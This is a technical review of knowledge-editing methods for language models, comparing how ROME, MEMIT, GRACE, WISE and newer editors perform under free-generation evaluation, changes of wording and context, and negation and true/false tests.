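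Harder questions do not explain the drop, because scores fall within each dataset. Averaged over Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8b, they fall from 95.6% under the usual test to 43.8% under WILD on zsRE, from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. On paraphrased QAEdit questions, they fall from 77.9% to 35.1%.

### Where the points go

To find out which change mattered most, Yang and colleagues took 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b and varied the conditions separately. They left out MEND, which doesn't work with this model's architecture. Each row below keeps the changes made in the rows above it (percent correct):

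| Condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, match ratio | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation, cut to the answer's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge in place of match ratio | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

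The instruction lowers ROME's score by 5.5 points, free generation by 7.9 and the judge by 6.8. Letting the model end its own answers lowers the score by another 22.7 points, more than half of the total loss.

These shares depend on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, ROME's score barely drops until the last step. The judge accepts 95.4% of its answers when they are limited to the length of the correct answer, and 47.8% when the model chooses where to stop. The instruction therefore makes the edited model worse at starting an answer and better at ending one. The effect is larger for FT-M, which scores 20.2% without the instruction and 52.8% with it when the model chooses where to stop.

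The size of ROME's loss is uncertain. It is about 30 points in the main experiment, where ROME scored 69.1% under WILD on all 10,467 questions for the same model, and about 43 points in the random sample of 3,000. A sample of that size should not score 13 points lower by chance, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

### GRACE and WISE

GRACE has the best locality of the methods in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) but generalizes poorly to paraphrases, and its design explains both results. According to *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), GRACE stores its edits in a table. Each entry has a key, which is the hidden state the edited question produced, a value to apply, and a radius. For a new question, GRACE finds the nearest key and applies its value only if the new hidden state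 lies within the radius. Otherwise the model answers as it did before editing.

Adding "Please answer the question" to the prompt seems to move the hidden state outside the radius within which GRACE applies an edit nearly every time. With that instruction, GRACE scores 41.2% under teacher forcing but only 3.6% when the model generates the answer without it, so the higher score is mostly partial credit. With the bare question, the lookup works, and the judge accepts 99.2% of answers when they are limited to the length of the correct answer, but only 30.1% when generation continues until the model stops on its own.

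Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of both GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text after a correct answer. Their figures support this for WISE, whose score falls at the last step from 48.2% to 10.8% with the instruction and from 70.0% to 4.6% without it. The figures don't support it for GRACE with the instruction, because its answers were already wrong before any extra text. Yang and colleagues also say both editors drop below 5%. That is true of GRACE on the edited questions, but WISE ranges from 2.4% on QAEdit with Mistral-7B to 52.1% on CounterFact with Llama-2-7b-chat.

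Edited models can keep writing after they give the new answer, probably because the editor optimizes only for that answer's tokens. GRACE and WISE both bring in stored material learned from the answer, which may be a poor guide to what should follow it. An edit strong enough to force a name may also make the model repeat it. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a model asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. If this explanation is right, training the edit to produce an end marker after the answer might recover some of the lost performance with little extra computation. Yang and colleagues leave the problem of making edited models stop reliably to future work.

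A single ROME edit doesn't seem to damage the model's answers in general. On Llama-3-8b, specificity in free generation was still 92.0%, so the trailing text mostly affects answers about the edited fact. But FT-M's specificity on the same model fell from 91.7% in the usual test to 61.0% in free generation.

### When a right answer continues badly

It is debatable whether a right answer followed by wrong text is a failed edit. Yang and colleagues give three examples of trailing text that would do different amounts of harm. One model repeated Röntgen's name ten times, but a reader would still learn who won the prize. Another, asked for the first woman nominated to India's upper house, correctly began with "Mary Kom" but went on to describe her as a boxer who qualified for the Olympics. A third, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which is useless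 even though it contains the right answer.

The judge's instructions treat repetition as an error, so all three kinds of continuation can fail. Yang and colleagues give examples of each kind but no counts, so clumsy answers can't be separated from false ones in the 22.7 points ROME loses. With the instruction, the share of ROME's edits that work is between 55.6%, if any bad continuation counts as failure, and 78.3%, if none does. Even 78.3% is 20 points below the original score. With the bare question, however, ignoring the continuation would bring ROME back up to 95.4%.

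Contradictory text should count as failure, because a person who needs to ask can't tell which half to believe. Repetition is a different kind of defect, and some later scoring rules treat it differently. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) accepts an output of up to 50 tokens if it contains the new answer and never mentions the old one. This rule allows rambling but rejects an output that says "English" and then returns to "French", though it would also reject "English, not French". *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) has a judge grade answers from 0 to 5. In its examples, an answer that starts from the edited fact and then retracts it gets 0, while one that drifts off the subject gets 3.

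### How reliable is the judge?

Yang and colleagues compared their judge with exact match on outputs cut to the length of the correct answer. For ROME with the instruction, the judge accepted 78.9% of outputs and exact match accepted 78.3%. For FT-M, the figures were 75.1% and 71.8%. The two methods agree closely here, but short outputs are easy to judge. The comparison does not cover longer outputs, which account for the largest losses.

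Gu, Huang and colleagues argue that this part of the protocol biases the judge's marks, because correct answers in editing datasets usually have fewer than five tokens while the judge may have to read outputs of up to 512. WILD cuts the output at the first full stop, so the objection probably matters most when a model never produces a stop token, as when it repeats a name without punctuation.

Their own results suggest that the judge isn't responsible for the main finding. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and with two learned editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit, and scored the edits on 1,000 zsRE facts in three ways (percent):

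| Model | Exact match with teacher forcing | Exact match without | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

The judge gives AlphaEdit a higher score than exact match does, presumably because it accepts a right answer in different words, but it gives RLEdit a lower one. Even in a comparison that doesn't use the judge, every editor loses at least 18 points without teacher forcing.

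Searching the output for the correct answer is an easier alternative, but it makes the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found this in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* when they checked 200 test cases by hand. One prompt asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, some sentences later, that he was born in Rome. The method counted this as a success. For one of the four editors in the study, such false positives became more common as the outputs grew longer.

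The scoring rule can change which editor looks best. Pohl and colleagues compared the four editors on GPT-J and CounterFact, making 16 edits at a time. MEMIT came first with 86.6% when they checked only whether the new answer was more probable than the old one. It came last with 31.2% under token-by-token scoring, and third with 46.2% when they searched generated text.

### A thousand edits in a row

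A model in use would need many corrections over time. Yang and colleagues therefore applied 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model, one after another, and tested them all at the end. They chose questions that all three models had originally answered wrongly. Averaged over the models (two for MEND), their results are as follows (percent):

| Editor | Success, usual test | Success, WILD | Specificity, WILD |
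|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 95.3 | 40.5 | 9.3 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 6.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 38.5 | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 68.8 | 10.9 | 9.7 |

The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average success of all editors except FT-M, but its own figures give that average only when FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is about 2.8%.

ROME and MEMIT fail even on the usual test, scoring below 7% with teacher forcing, because the accumulated edits have damaged the model. For FT-M and WISE, the usual test misses most of the failures. FT-M scores 95.3% on it, but more than half of its edits fail in free generation. WISE's score drops even more, from 68.8% to 10.9%. GRACE leaves every unrelated answer intact but hardly ever gives the new answer.

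FT-M's 40.5% covers results ranging from 53.1% on Llama-2-7b-chat to 22.9% on Llama-3-8b, and on zsRE the Llama-3-8b figure is only 1.3%. Over 90% of the unrelated answers were also lost, so the edited model is hardly usable, although other forms of fine-tuning may do better.

Grouping the edits did not solve the problem. On Llama-3-8b, MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, and FT-M worked best when it made them one at a time, but neither reached 30%. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored well at first, but its score fell sharply as later batches were added.

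### Newer editors under the same protocol

Yang and colleagues aptly describe their work as an existence proof, since they tested six editors, all as implemented in EasyEdit, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Unsuitable settings alone can make an editor look useless. Gu, Huang and colleagues report that AlphaEdit scores zero on Mistral, a model for which AlphaEdit's creators had published no settings. A very low score for one editor on one model may therefore be weak evidence about the method.

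Later papers test edits in free generation. *EtCon* (2025) has a judge read the complete output, up to the model's stop token, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) use WILD for their main results and put teacher-forced scores in an appendix, saying they don't expect those scores to carry over to real use.

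Ikram and colleagues report much better results than those from 2025. Their method, CrispEdit, is a form of fine-tuning that avoids changes that would strongly affect the model's general abilities. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a question-answering instruction in the prompt, CrispEdit scored 80.5%, AlphaEdit 70.1% and MEMIT 0.1%. Collapse after 1,000 edits therefore depends on the editor and settings. Ikram and colleagues were testing their own method against its rivals, which is a reason for some caution about its lead. They had no interest in raising AlphaEdit's score, so it is better evidence that an editor can still work in free generation after thousands of edits, though AlphaEdit's edits also considerably reduced the model's general abilities.

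The improved scores still depend on the prompt. Without the instruction, AlphaEdit's score on the same zsRE edits fell from 70.1% to 48.1%, and CrispEdit's fell from 80.5% to 57.4%. On CounterFact, CrispEdit's score fell further, from 79.4% to 38.4%.

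## Changes of wording and surrounding text

Removing one short instruction from the prompt cost AlphaEdit 22 points on zsRE, and people who use a model vary their prompts far more than that. The second premise is that an edit keeps working when they do. For the edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, a prompt can differ from the edited one in four ways:

- The question uses other words, as in "Which language did Danielle Darrieux speak first?"
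- The subject's name takes another form or order, as in "Darrieux, Danielle".
- An instruction such as "Answer in a few words" comes before the question.
- Other text comes first, such as a paragraph about her films or several turns of conversation.

Using a different form of the subject's name, or putting an instruction or a paragraph before it, changes the key at the end of the name and therefore the share $g(k)$ of the edit that the prompt receives. Changing only the words after the name doesn't change the key, because these models process text from left to right. If the model then returns to its original answer, "French", the edit was applied in full at the edited layer and the failure happened later in the computation.

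### How far success falls

Ma and colleagues tested six editors on Llama-2-7B-chat, making one edit at a time and letting the model write freely. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer appeared in the output, and also counted how often the old answer appeared. They placed some prompts after the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the old answer removed, or after a dialogue based on that profile. They also had a language model rewrite prompts as longer sentences with a blank for the answer, and replaced the subject's name with a pronoun.

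Here are the results for four of the editors on CounterFact (percent of outputs containing each answer):

| Prompt | ROME, new | ROME, old | MEMIT, new | MEMIT, old | SERAC, new | IKE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 99.9 | – | 99.9 | – | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Paraphrase | 74.7 | 2.2 | 78.2 | 2.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Sentence with a blank | 66.7 | 8.1 | 73.4 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 97.8 |
| Edited prompt after profile | 55.7 | 26.3 | 81.2 | 14.5 | 70.9 | 93.2 |
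| Edited prompt after dialogue | 56.7 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 9.7 | 69.8 | 93.6 |
| Pronoun for name, after profile | 21.3 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 5.3 | 83.5 |

SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. The classifier recognizes paraphrases but almost never a sentence with a blank, so SERAC's success falls from 100.0% to 1.4%. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with examples of how to use it, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It does best here, but *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* reports only 0–1% success for IKE with 1,000 edits and a stricter scoring rule.

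The pronoun test is the most worrying for ROME and MEMIT, because people in conversation rarely repeat a full name. When the question uses "she", the name appears only in the earlier text, and attention has to bring the new answer forward from there. MEMIT's edits still worked in about 40% of these cases and ROME's in about 21%.

The old answer also returns more often as the new one fails. Another editor in the study, KN, hardly ever installs the new answer, so its results show roughly how the model behaves without a working edit. After the profile, the model gave the old answer 50.8% of the time with KN and 26.3% with ROME, so ROME's edits were still suppressing many of the old answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppresses the old answer without erasing it, which fits how these editors add a new signal to what the model already computes.

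On zsRE, the profile did more harm. ROME's success dropped from 95.9% to 20.9%, and MEMIT's from 92.5% to 40.3%.

Even these results may overstate how well the editing methods work, because the two datasets mostly concern obscure subjects. Many of their subjects have 100 to 1,000 Wikipedia page views a month, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for many subjects in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. When Ma and colleagues sorted CounterFact by popularity, success on the edited prompts fell slightly for popular subjects, but success on paraphrases fell much more. ROME's paraphrase success was around 14% below average for the most viewed subjects and 21% below for those with the most links in Wikidata. The corresponding gaps for MEMIT were around 11% and 13%. The old answer probably appears more often in the training data when the subject is popular, so it is harder to override.

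Edits fail about as often when the subject's name is written differently as when the question is paraphrased. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, edited Llama-2-7B on 400 CounterFact facts that it already got right, again one at a time. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate ten other ways of writing each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", and checked whether the new answer was still the most probable one. ROME's success rate fell from 100.0% to 62.6% with the new names, and MEMIT's fell from 99.3% to 73.4%. With paraphrased questions, ROME's was 63.8% and MEMIT's was 71.9%.

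Yan and colleagues also put the tokens of each name in random order, which cut ROME's score to 13.7% and MEMIT's to 32.0%. This test is much less useful because, as they acknowledge, a scrambled name no longer means the same thing. A model that doesn't apply an edit about Slovenia to "ia Sloven" arguably hasn't made an error.

An added instruction usually does little harm to an isolated ROME edit, as the loss of 5.5 points on QAEdit under teacher forcing suggests. It matters more when an editor has changed several facts about one subject at once, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT built for it, and S2RKE, a dataset of such facts. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, success was 99.2% on the declarative sentences used for editing, but 75.5% when the tester asked a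 question and told the model to answer briefly. The unedited model already scored 26.0% on those questions, so the edits account for only part of the 75.5%.

### What kind of text does the damage

The length of the preceding text alone doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Yan and colleagues put 512 tokens of random Wikipedia text before the edited prompt, ROME still succeeded 89.8% of the time and MEMIT 94.3%. Ma and colleagues found much lower success after a profile of the subject, 55.7% for ROME and 81.2% for MEMIT. Adding an unrelated person's profile in front of that one lowered success only a little further, to 51.7% and 79.9%.

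A dataset called CHED, introduced in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tests the effect of related text more directly. Its creators started from CounterFact and did the following for each fact:

1. They collected the entities that Wikidata links directly to the subject, the old answer and the new answer.
2. From each group, they took the ten entities that were rarest in the whole collection, and kept the five closest in meaning to the word they were linked to.
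3. They had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words around each entity, leading into the edited prompt.

One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. Wikidata links basketball to FIBA, its international governing body, so one of CHED's sentences for this edit says that FIBA regulates international competitions. Other sentences in CHED name the subject, the old answer or the new answer.

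The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits with MEMIT (percent), under the 50-token rule that rejects any output mentioning the old answer.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited model | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 |
| Names the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 |
| Names the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 |
| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 |
| Related to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 |
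| Related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 |
| Related to the new answer | 13.0 | 88.0 |

The unedited model scores 40.1% after sentences that name the new answer, which shows how often a model will repeat a word it has just read. MEMIT's 93.6% in that row is therefore weak evidence about the edit's effect.

A sentence related to the old answer lowers MEMIT's success rate by 18 points, even without mentioning that answer. The related word causes nearly all of this drop, since putting the bare word before the prompt gave almost the same result (73.2%) as a full sentence. But CHED uses words chosen to be distracting. In an earlier trial with common linked words instead of rare ones, success was 88.0%. A passing mention of a related topic will therefore probably do less harm than the CHED results suggest.

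The scoring rule also affects the size of the drop. In a separate comparison that checked only the first 10 tokens, MEMIT scored 86.5% after sentences related to the old answer, instead of 72.7%. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, the model often gave the new answer first and mentioned the old one later. That would be a problem for someone reading the whole paragraph, though not for someone who wanted a single word.

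In that comparison, MEMIT's success also fell from 86.5% to 73.9% when the sentence was part of the user's message instead of directly before the prompt. With random sentences, the same change lowered it only from 92.4% to 87.4%. In ordinary chatbot use, the distracting text is in the user's message, so tests that place it directly before the prompt probably underestimate the problem.

An edited model can give the new answer and then abandon it later in a conversation. Ma and colleagues took 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each fact through related topics, without supplying the new answer. In 38% of the dialogues, the edited model gave the new answer and later returned to the old one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer and settled on neither. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model became confused about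 this after correctly recalling that Dawkins is a biologist. Annotators also found obvious hallucinations in 78% of the dialogues, but these are harder to attribute to the edits because the model, Llama-2-7B-chat, also hallucinates without editing.

### Why the edit misses

Yan and colleagues explain these failures by the instability of keys. They measure how close a key $k$ is to the edited key $k_*$ with

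$$\beta(k) = k^T C^{-1} k_*$$

which is the numerator of $g(k)$. They call this whitened similarity, because multiplying by $C^{-1}$ evens out the directions that ordinary text uses most. An edit is robust if $\beta$ stays above some minimum for every way of referring to the subject, and specific if it stays below some maximum for everything else.

They measured this on 100 CounterFact facts with Llama-2, scaling the similarity so that the original prompt scores 1. Other names and scrambled names generally scored below 0.4, and some were no closer to the edited key than a random key was. After a long unrelated context, the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Consistent with these scores, long contexts lowered the success rates much less than new names did.

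Yan's team got less convincing results when they searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated subjects with similar keys. The closest match to Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", the first name of another basketball player. An exhaustive search will find some close matches for almost any subject, so this match doesn't show how often an edit to Jordan would change an answer about Kobe Bryant. In the same study, ROME left 96.1% of answers about related facts intact.

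Liu, Si and colleagues add a second quantity, the amount of change that an edit can absorb. Let $k_o$ be the key from the edited sentence and $\tilde k$ the key from a new wording. The activation deviation is the difference between what the weight change $\Delta W$ adds in the two cases:

$$D = \|\Delta W(\tilde k - k_o)\|$$

The tolerance radius $R$ is the size of the largest random disturbance to the value vector under which the model still gives the new answer at least 90% of the time. On this account, recall fails when $D$ exceeds $R$.

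They measured the radius and the deviation on 200 samples with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average radius was 92.9 for isolated edits but only 23.3 for edits to several facts about one subject, because MEMIT-Merge has to find a single value vector that produces all the new answers, and few vectors do. The average deviation was 26.1, just above the smaller radius.

Liu's team attributes the size of the deviation to $C^{-1}$. A subject's keys were very similar across sentence forms, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92, but $C^{-1}$ magnifies differences in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix cut the deviation to 17.4, below the radius. The constructed example showed the same trade-off, because using $C$ kept the edit from affecting a different subject but also weakened it after a long context.

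The evidence is thinner on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There the same replacement lowered the deviation from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the radius of 1.7. The mathematical argument has a gap too. With $E$ for the residuals and $K$ for the edited keys, the deviation can be written as

$$D = \|E\,(I + K^TC^{-1}K)^{-1}K^TC^{-1}(\tilde k - k_o)\|$$

The proof assumes that $K^TC^{-1}(\tilde k - k_o)$ is close to zero. But if it were zero, $D$ would also be zero, leaving nothing to explain. The argument therefore rests on the measurements, which compare averages. A new wording also shifts the value in a specific direction, to which the model may be more or less sensitive than to random disturbances. A sharper test would check whether $D > R$ predicts which individual edits fail.

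The wide radius for isolated edits is also hard to reconcile with the failures that Ma and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found when they edited one fact at a time. Those two studies used a different model and other changes of wording, so the findings don't contradict each other, but the radius is unlikely to explain every failure. Liu's team doesn't see a wide radius as purely good, because they suspect that the model has overfitted and tends to produce the new answer whenever the subject comes up.

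When an editor trains a model on a whole passage, the edit can also fail because the surrounding text is missing when the model is questioned. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict each next token of passages containing several facts. They used ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that train small added matrices, LoRA and AdaLoRA. When they then asked about each fact separately, the answers were worse for facts that came later in the passage, with drops of up to 56.0% in word overlap with the correct answer.

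Their explanation is that the model learns each fact together with all the text before it. In their example, a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and later mentions that he won the 2022 World Cup. Training links the win to both Messi and the birth date, so a question without the birth date may not bring back the win. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer after a single training step. The update ties the answer to a blend of one relevant token and one incidental token. If the incidental token is missing, the model returns to what it associated with the relevant token before the update.

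To test this, Zhou and colleagues put the earlier part of the passage back in front of each question, after making sure it didn't contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer nearly recovered, even for facts late in the passage. This is good evidence that the model had stored the facts but couldn't recall them from the question alone. It is not quite conclusive, because related text can also help a model guess an answer it never learned.

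### What the remedies gain and what they cost

Three remedies, REP, CoRE and RoSE, modify locate-then-edit methods, and the papers introducing them also report the effect on other facts. The table gives percentages for each remedy and the editor it modifies. The tests of specificity differ, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Original editor | Changed condition | Success | Specificity |
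|---|---|---|---|---|
| REP | ROME | Names not used in training | 62.6 → 75.5 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| CoRE | MEMIT | Sentence related to old answer | 72.7 → 83.1 | 34.7 → 34.8 |
| RoSE | MEMIT-Merge | Question with instruction | 75.5 → 86.7 | 63.8 → 63.3 |

REP, from Yan and colleagues, is a small trained module that adjusts keys before they reach the edited matrix:

$$\hat k = k + f_{\text{gate}}(k)\,f_{\text{proj}}(k)$$

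The projection $f_{\text{proj}}$ moves the keys of other names for the subject toward the edited key, and the gate $f_{\text{gate}}$ determines whether each token gets the adjustment. Training also penalizes any movement of the edited key. The module never receives the new answer.

REP helps about half as much on names outside its training set. With ROME, it added 27.0 points on names from the set and 12.9 on others. The largest gain that Yan's team reports is 66.4 points, for scrambled names from the training set with an editor called EMMET. For scrambled names outside the set, the gain was 26.0. Paraphrased questions gained only 3.1 points with ROME, which is unsurprising if many of those failures happen after the key, where REP can't correct them. REP also needs extra training, and the tests cover only one edit at a time.

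CoRE changes how MEMIT searches for the value vector. MEMIT uses short random prefixes that begin with words like "The" or "Therefore", which have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses 15 sentences instead, five each about the subject, the old answer and the new answer. It also penalizes differences between the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ that the model computes after different prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD_h}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\|h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\|^2$$

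Here $L$ is the number of layers in the sum, $D_h$ is the length of a hidden state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to find a value that produces the new answer without depending on any one context. Editing with MEMIT had made the hidden states vary more between contexts, and the penalty largely reversed this. But most of the improvement came from the better prefixes, which by themselves raised the success rate after sentences related to the old answer from 72.7% to 80.1%. The penalty added another 3 points.

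The gain extends to text in the user's message, where success rose from 73.9% to 84.9%. It is much smaller on zsRE, where the score on paraphrased questions rose only from 44.6% to 46.0%. CoRE is almost as specific as MEMIT, but both score well below the unedited model's 48.1% on the same specificity test.

Resistance to distracting text can be a sign of damage, because an edit that affects nearly everything will also survive most changes of context. EMMET scored 90.5% after sentences related to the old answer, higher than CoRE, but its specificity was 14.7%. The edited model's average on five tests of general ability fell from 49.9% to 7.4%.

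RoSE, from Liu, Si and colleagues, replaces $C$ with the identity matrix to reduce the deviation. To widen the tolerance radius, it averages the training signal over eight phrasings of each fact before combining the facts. The phrasings vary in linguistic form, so a question with an instruction differs less from the phrasings used in RoSE than from those used in MEMIT-Merge. A harder test used questions about facts from long conversations, including some that required combining facts or working out dates. The average overlap with the correct answers rose from 15.9% to 21.9% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 14.4% to 24.5% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but most answers were still wrong.

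RoSE loses little specificity partly because the test uses unrelated subjects, whose keys barely overlap, so dropping $C$ does them little harm. Keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" overlap more, with a cosine similarity of around 0.5. After an edit that made Elon Musk responsible for releasing the iPhone 16, the model also named him as responsible for releasing the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps $C$, so $C$ did not prevent it.

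Zhou and colleagues first tried two simple fixes for training on passages. Splitting the passage into sentences slightly improved answers about later facts but made those about early facts much worse, perhaps because a sentence beginning with "he" no longer showed who "he" was. Training on paraphrased passages lowered scores throughout. In CoRE, by contrast, more varied text helped. The difference suggests that varying the wording helps little if each fact still follows the same information.

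Their own remedy, COIN, trains the model to make similar predictions from the whole preceding text and from only its last few tokens. For a token at position $t$ and a window of $w$ tokens, it adds this penalty to the usual training error:

$$\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-w+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are. A further penalty discourages weight changes in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. With ordinary fine-tuning, word overlap was 41.8% lower on questions about facts after the sixth in a passage than on questions about the first. With COIN, it was 22.9% lower. The remaining gap may come from the fixed window, since some facts need more preceding text than others to make sense.

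On UnKEBench, another set of passages with questions, COIN raised the average overlap from 36.0% to 44.5% with Llama3-8B, which Zhou's team reports as a relative improvement of 23.6%. They also found that the model kept its general abilities on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, after 256 edits. GLUE can reveal broad damage, but it doesn't test whether an edit about Messi has changed the model's answers about other footballers.

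## Giving the new answer and treating it as true

Part of the third premise is that a model that gives the new answer also treats it as true. Such a model should complete the sentence about Danielle Darrieux with "English", call the statement true, and pick English over French. It should also draw conclusions from the statement, but that takes reasoning as well. Editors optimize only for completing the sentence. Whether the edited model also judges and chooses correctly depends heavily on the editor and the model.

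### Completing a negated sentence

A model edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine locate-then-edit methods, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. They also made edits from negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", and tested every edit with both affirmative and negated prompts.

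The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edit's target answer after being edited with MEMIT (percent, exact match). MQuAKE is a dataset built for questions that combine several facts.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
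| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

When only one of the edit and the prompt contains "not", the edit's target is the wrong answer. On CounterFact, when an ordinary edit was followed by a negated prompt, the model still gave the target 69.4% of the time with one editing method, and between 66.9% and 76.7% of the time with the other eight.

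The negated edits said that an answer was wrong, for example that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English. That is true, so the edit should leave "French" in place. But after MEMIT made such edits on CounterFact, the model answered 81.5% of the plain prompts with the answer that the edit had ruled out.

This is less surprising because the words after Darrieux's name don't change the key. The edited matrices add the same vector whether the prompt ends in "is" or "is not", and only later layers can treat the two prompts differently. If that vector mainly makes "English" more likely, the model will tend to write "English" either way.

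Liu and colleagues call this a shortcut and compare it to an adversarial attack, in which a little meaningless noise makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Editing and the attack both search for a small change that produces a chosen output. The comparison fits in one respect, because the editor rewards "English" where it is right and does almost nothing to discourage it where it is wrong. But unlike the noise, an edit that links Darrieux to English is meaningful. It has the right subject and the right answer, though it seems to lack the relation between them. Such a link would also pass most paraphrase tests, so a high generalization score can't rule it out.

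The Wiki-Counterfact results don't fit Liu and colleagues' claim that every method collapses on every dataset. After an ordinary edit and a negated prompt, none of the nine editors scored above 8.2% with Llama or 14.8% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As further support for their argument, Liu and colleagues write that wrong answers are usually more common on this dataset than on the others, but their table for Llama shows the opposite.

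However, a low score here doesn't necessarily mean the model understood the negation. Under the loose rule, MEMIT's score rises from 6.2% to 80.3%, because the new answer usually still ranked above the old one even though the model wrote something else. The wording of the prompts may be the reason. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prompt from this dataset that begins "The name of the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio is". If "not" is added, a natural next word is one such as "known" or "given", whereas after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" it is the name of a language.

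Small models may also handle negation badly without any editing. A tester could check this by measuring how often the unedited model writes "French" after "is not". If it did so 70% of the time, the edited fact would behave much like the facts the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models on negated prompts, so we can't conclude from the 69.4% that editing causes the problem. This objection applies less to the result for negated edits, because its test prompts contain no negation and the unedited model would mostly have given the old answer.

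### Judging a statement true

In a second test, Liu and colleagues joined each prompt to its new answer and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, replying only "True" or "False". Here are the results for MEMIT (percent):

| Dataset | Llama gives new answer | Llama calls it true | Qwen gives new answer | Qwen calls it true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
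| zsRE | 95.5 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |

The editor matters less here than the model and dataset. AlphaEdit did best with Llama on CounterFact, where the model called 76.5% of the new statements true, but with Qwen it scored only 31.2%. AlphaEdit also showed no drop with Llama on Wiki-Counterfact, where the model gave the new answer 65.4% of the time and called it true 65.8% of the time.

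Liu and colleagues argue that the two tasks are about equally hard, so a model that had learned the fact should do well on both. They don't test that assumption. They ran the unedited models on the true/false questions only to decide which items to leave out. They dropped items that the unedited model didn't answer with "True" or "False", and items that the model called true both before and after the edit. They kept items that it called true before and false afterward and counted them as failures, which lowers the scores somewhat.

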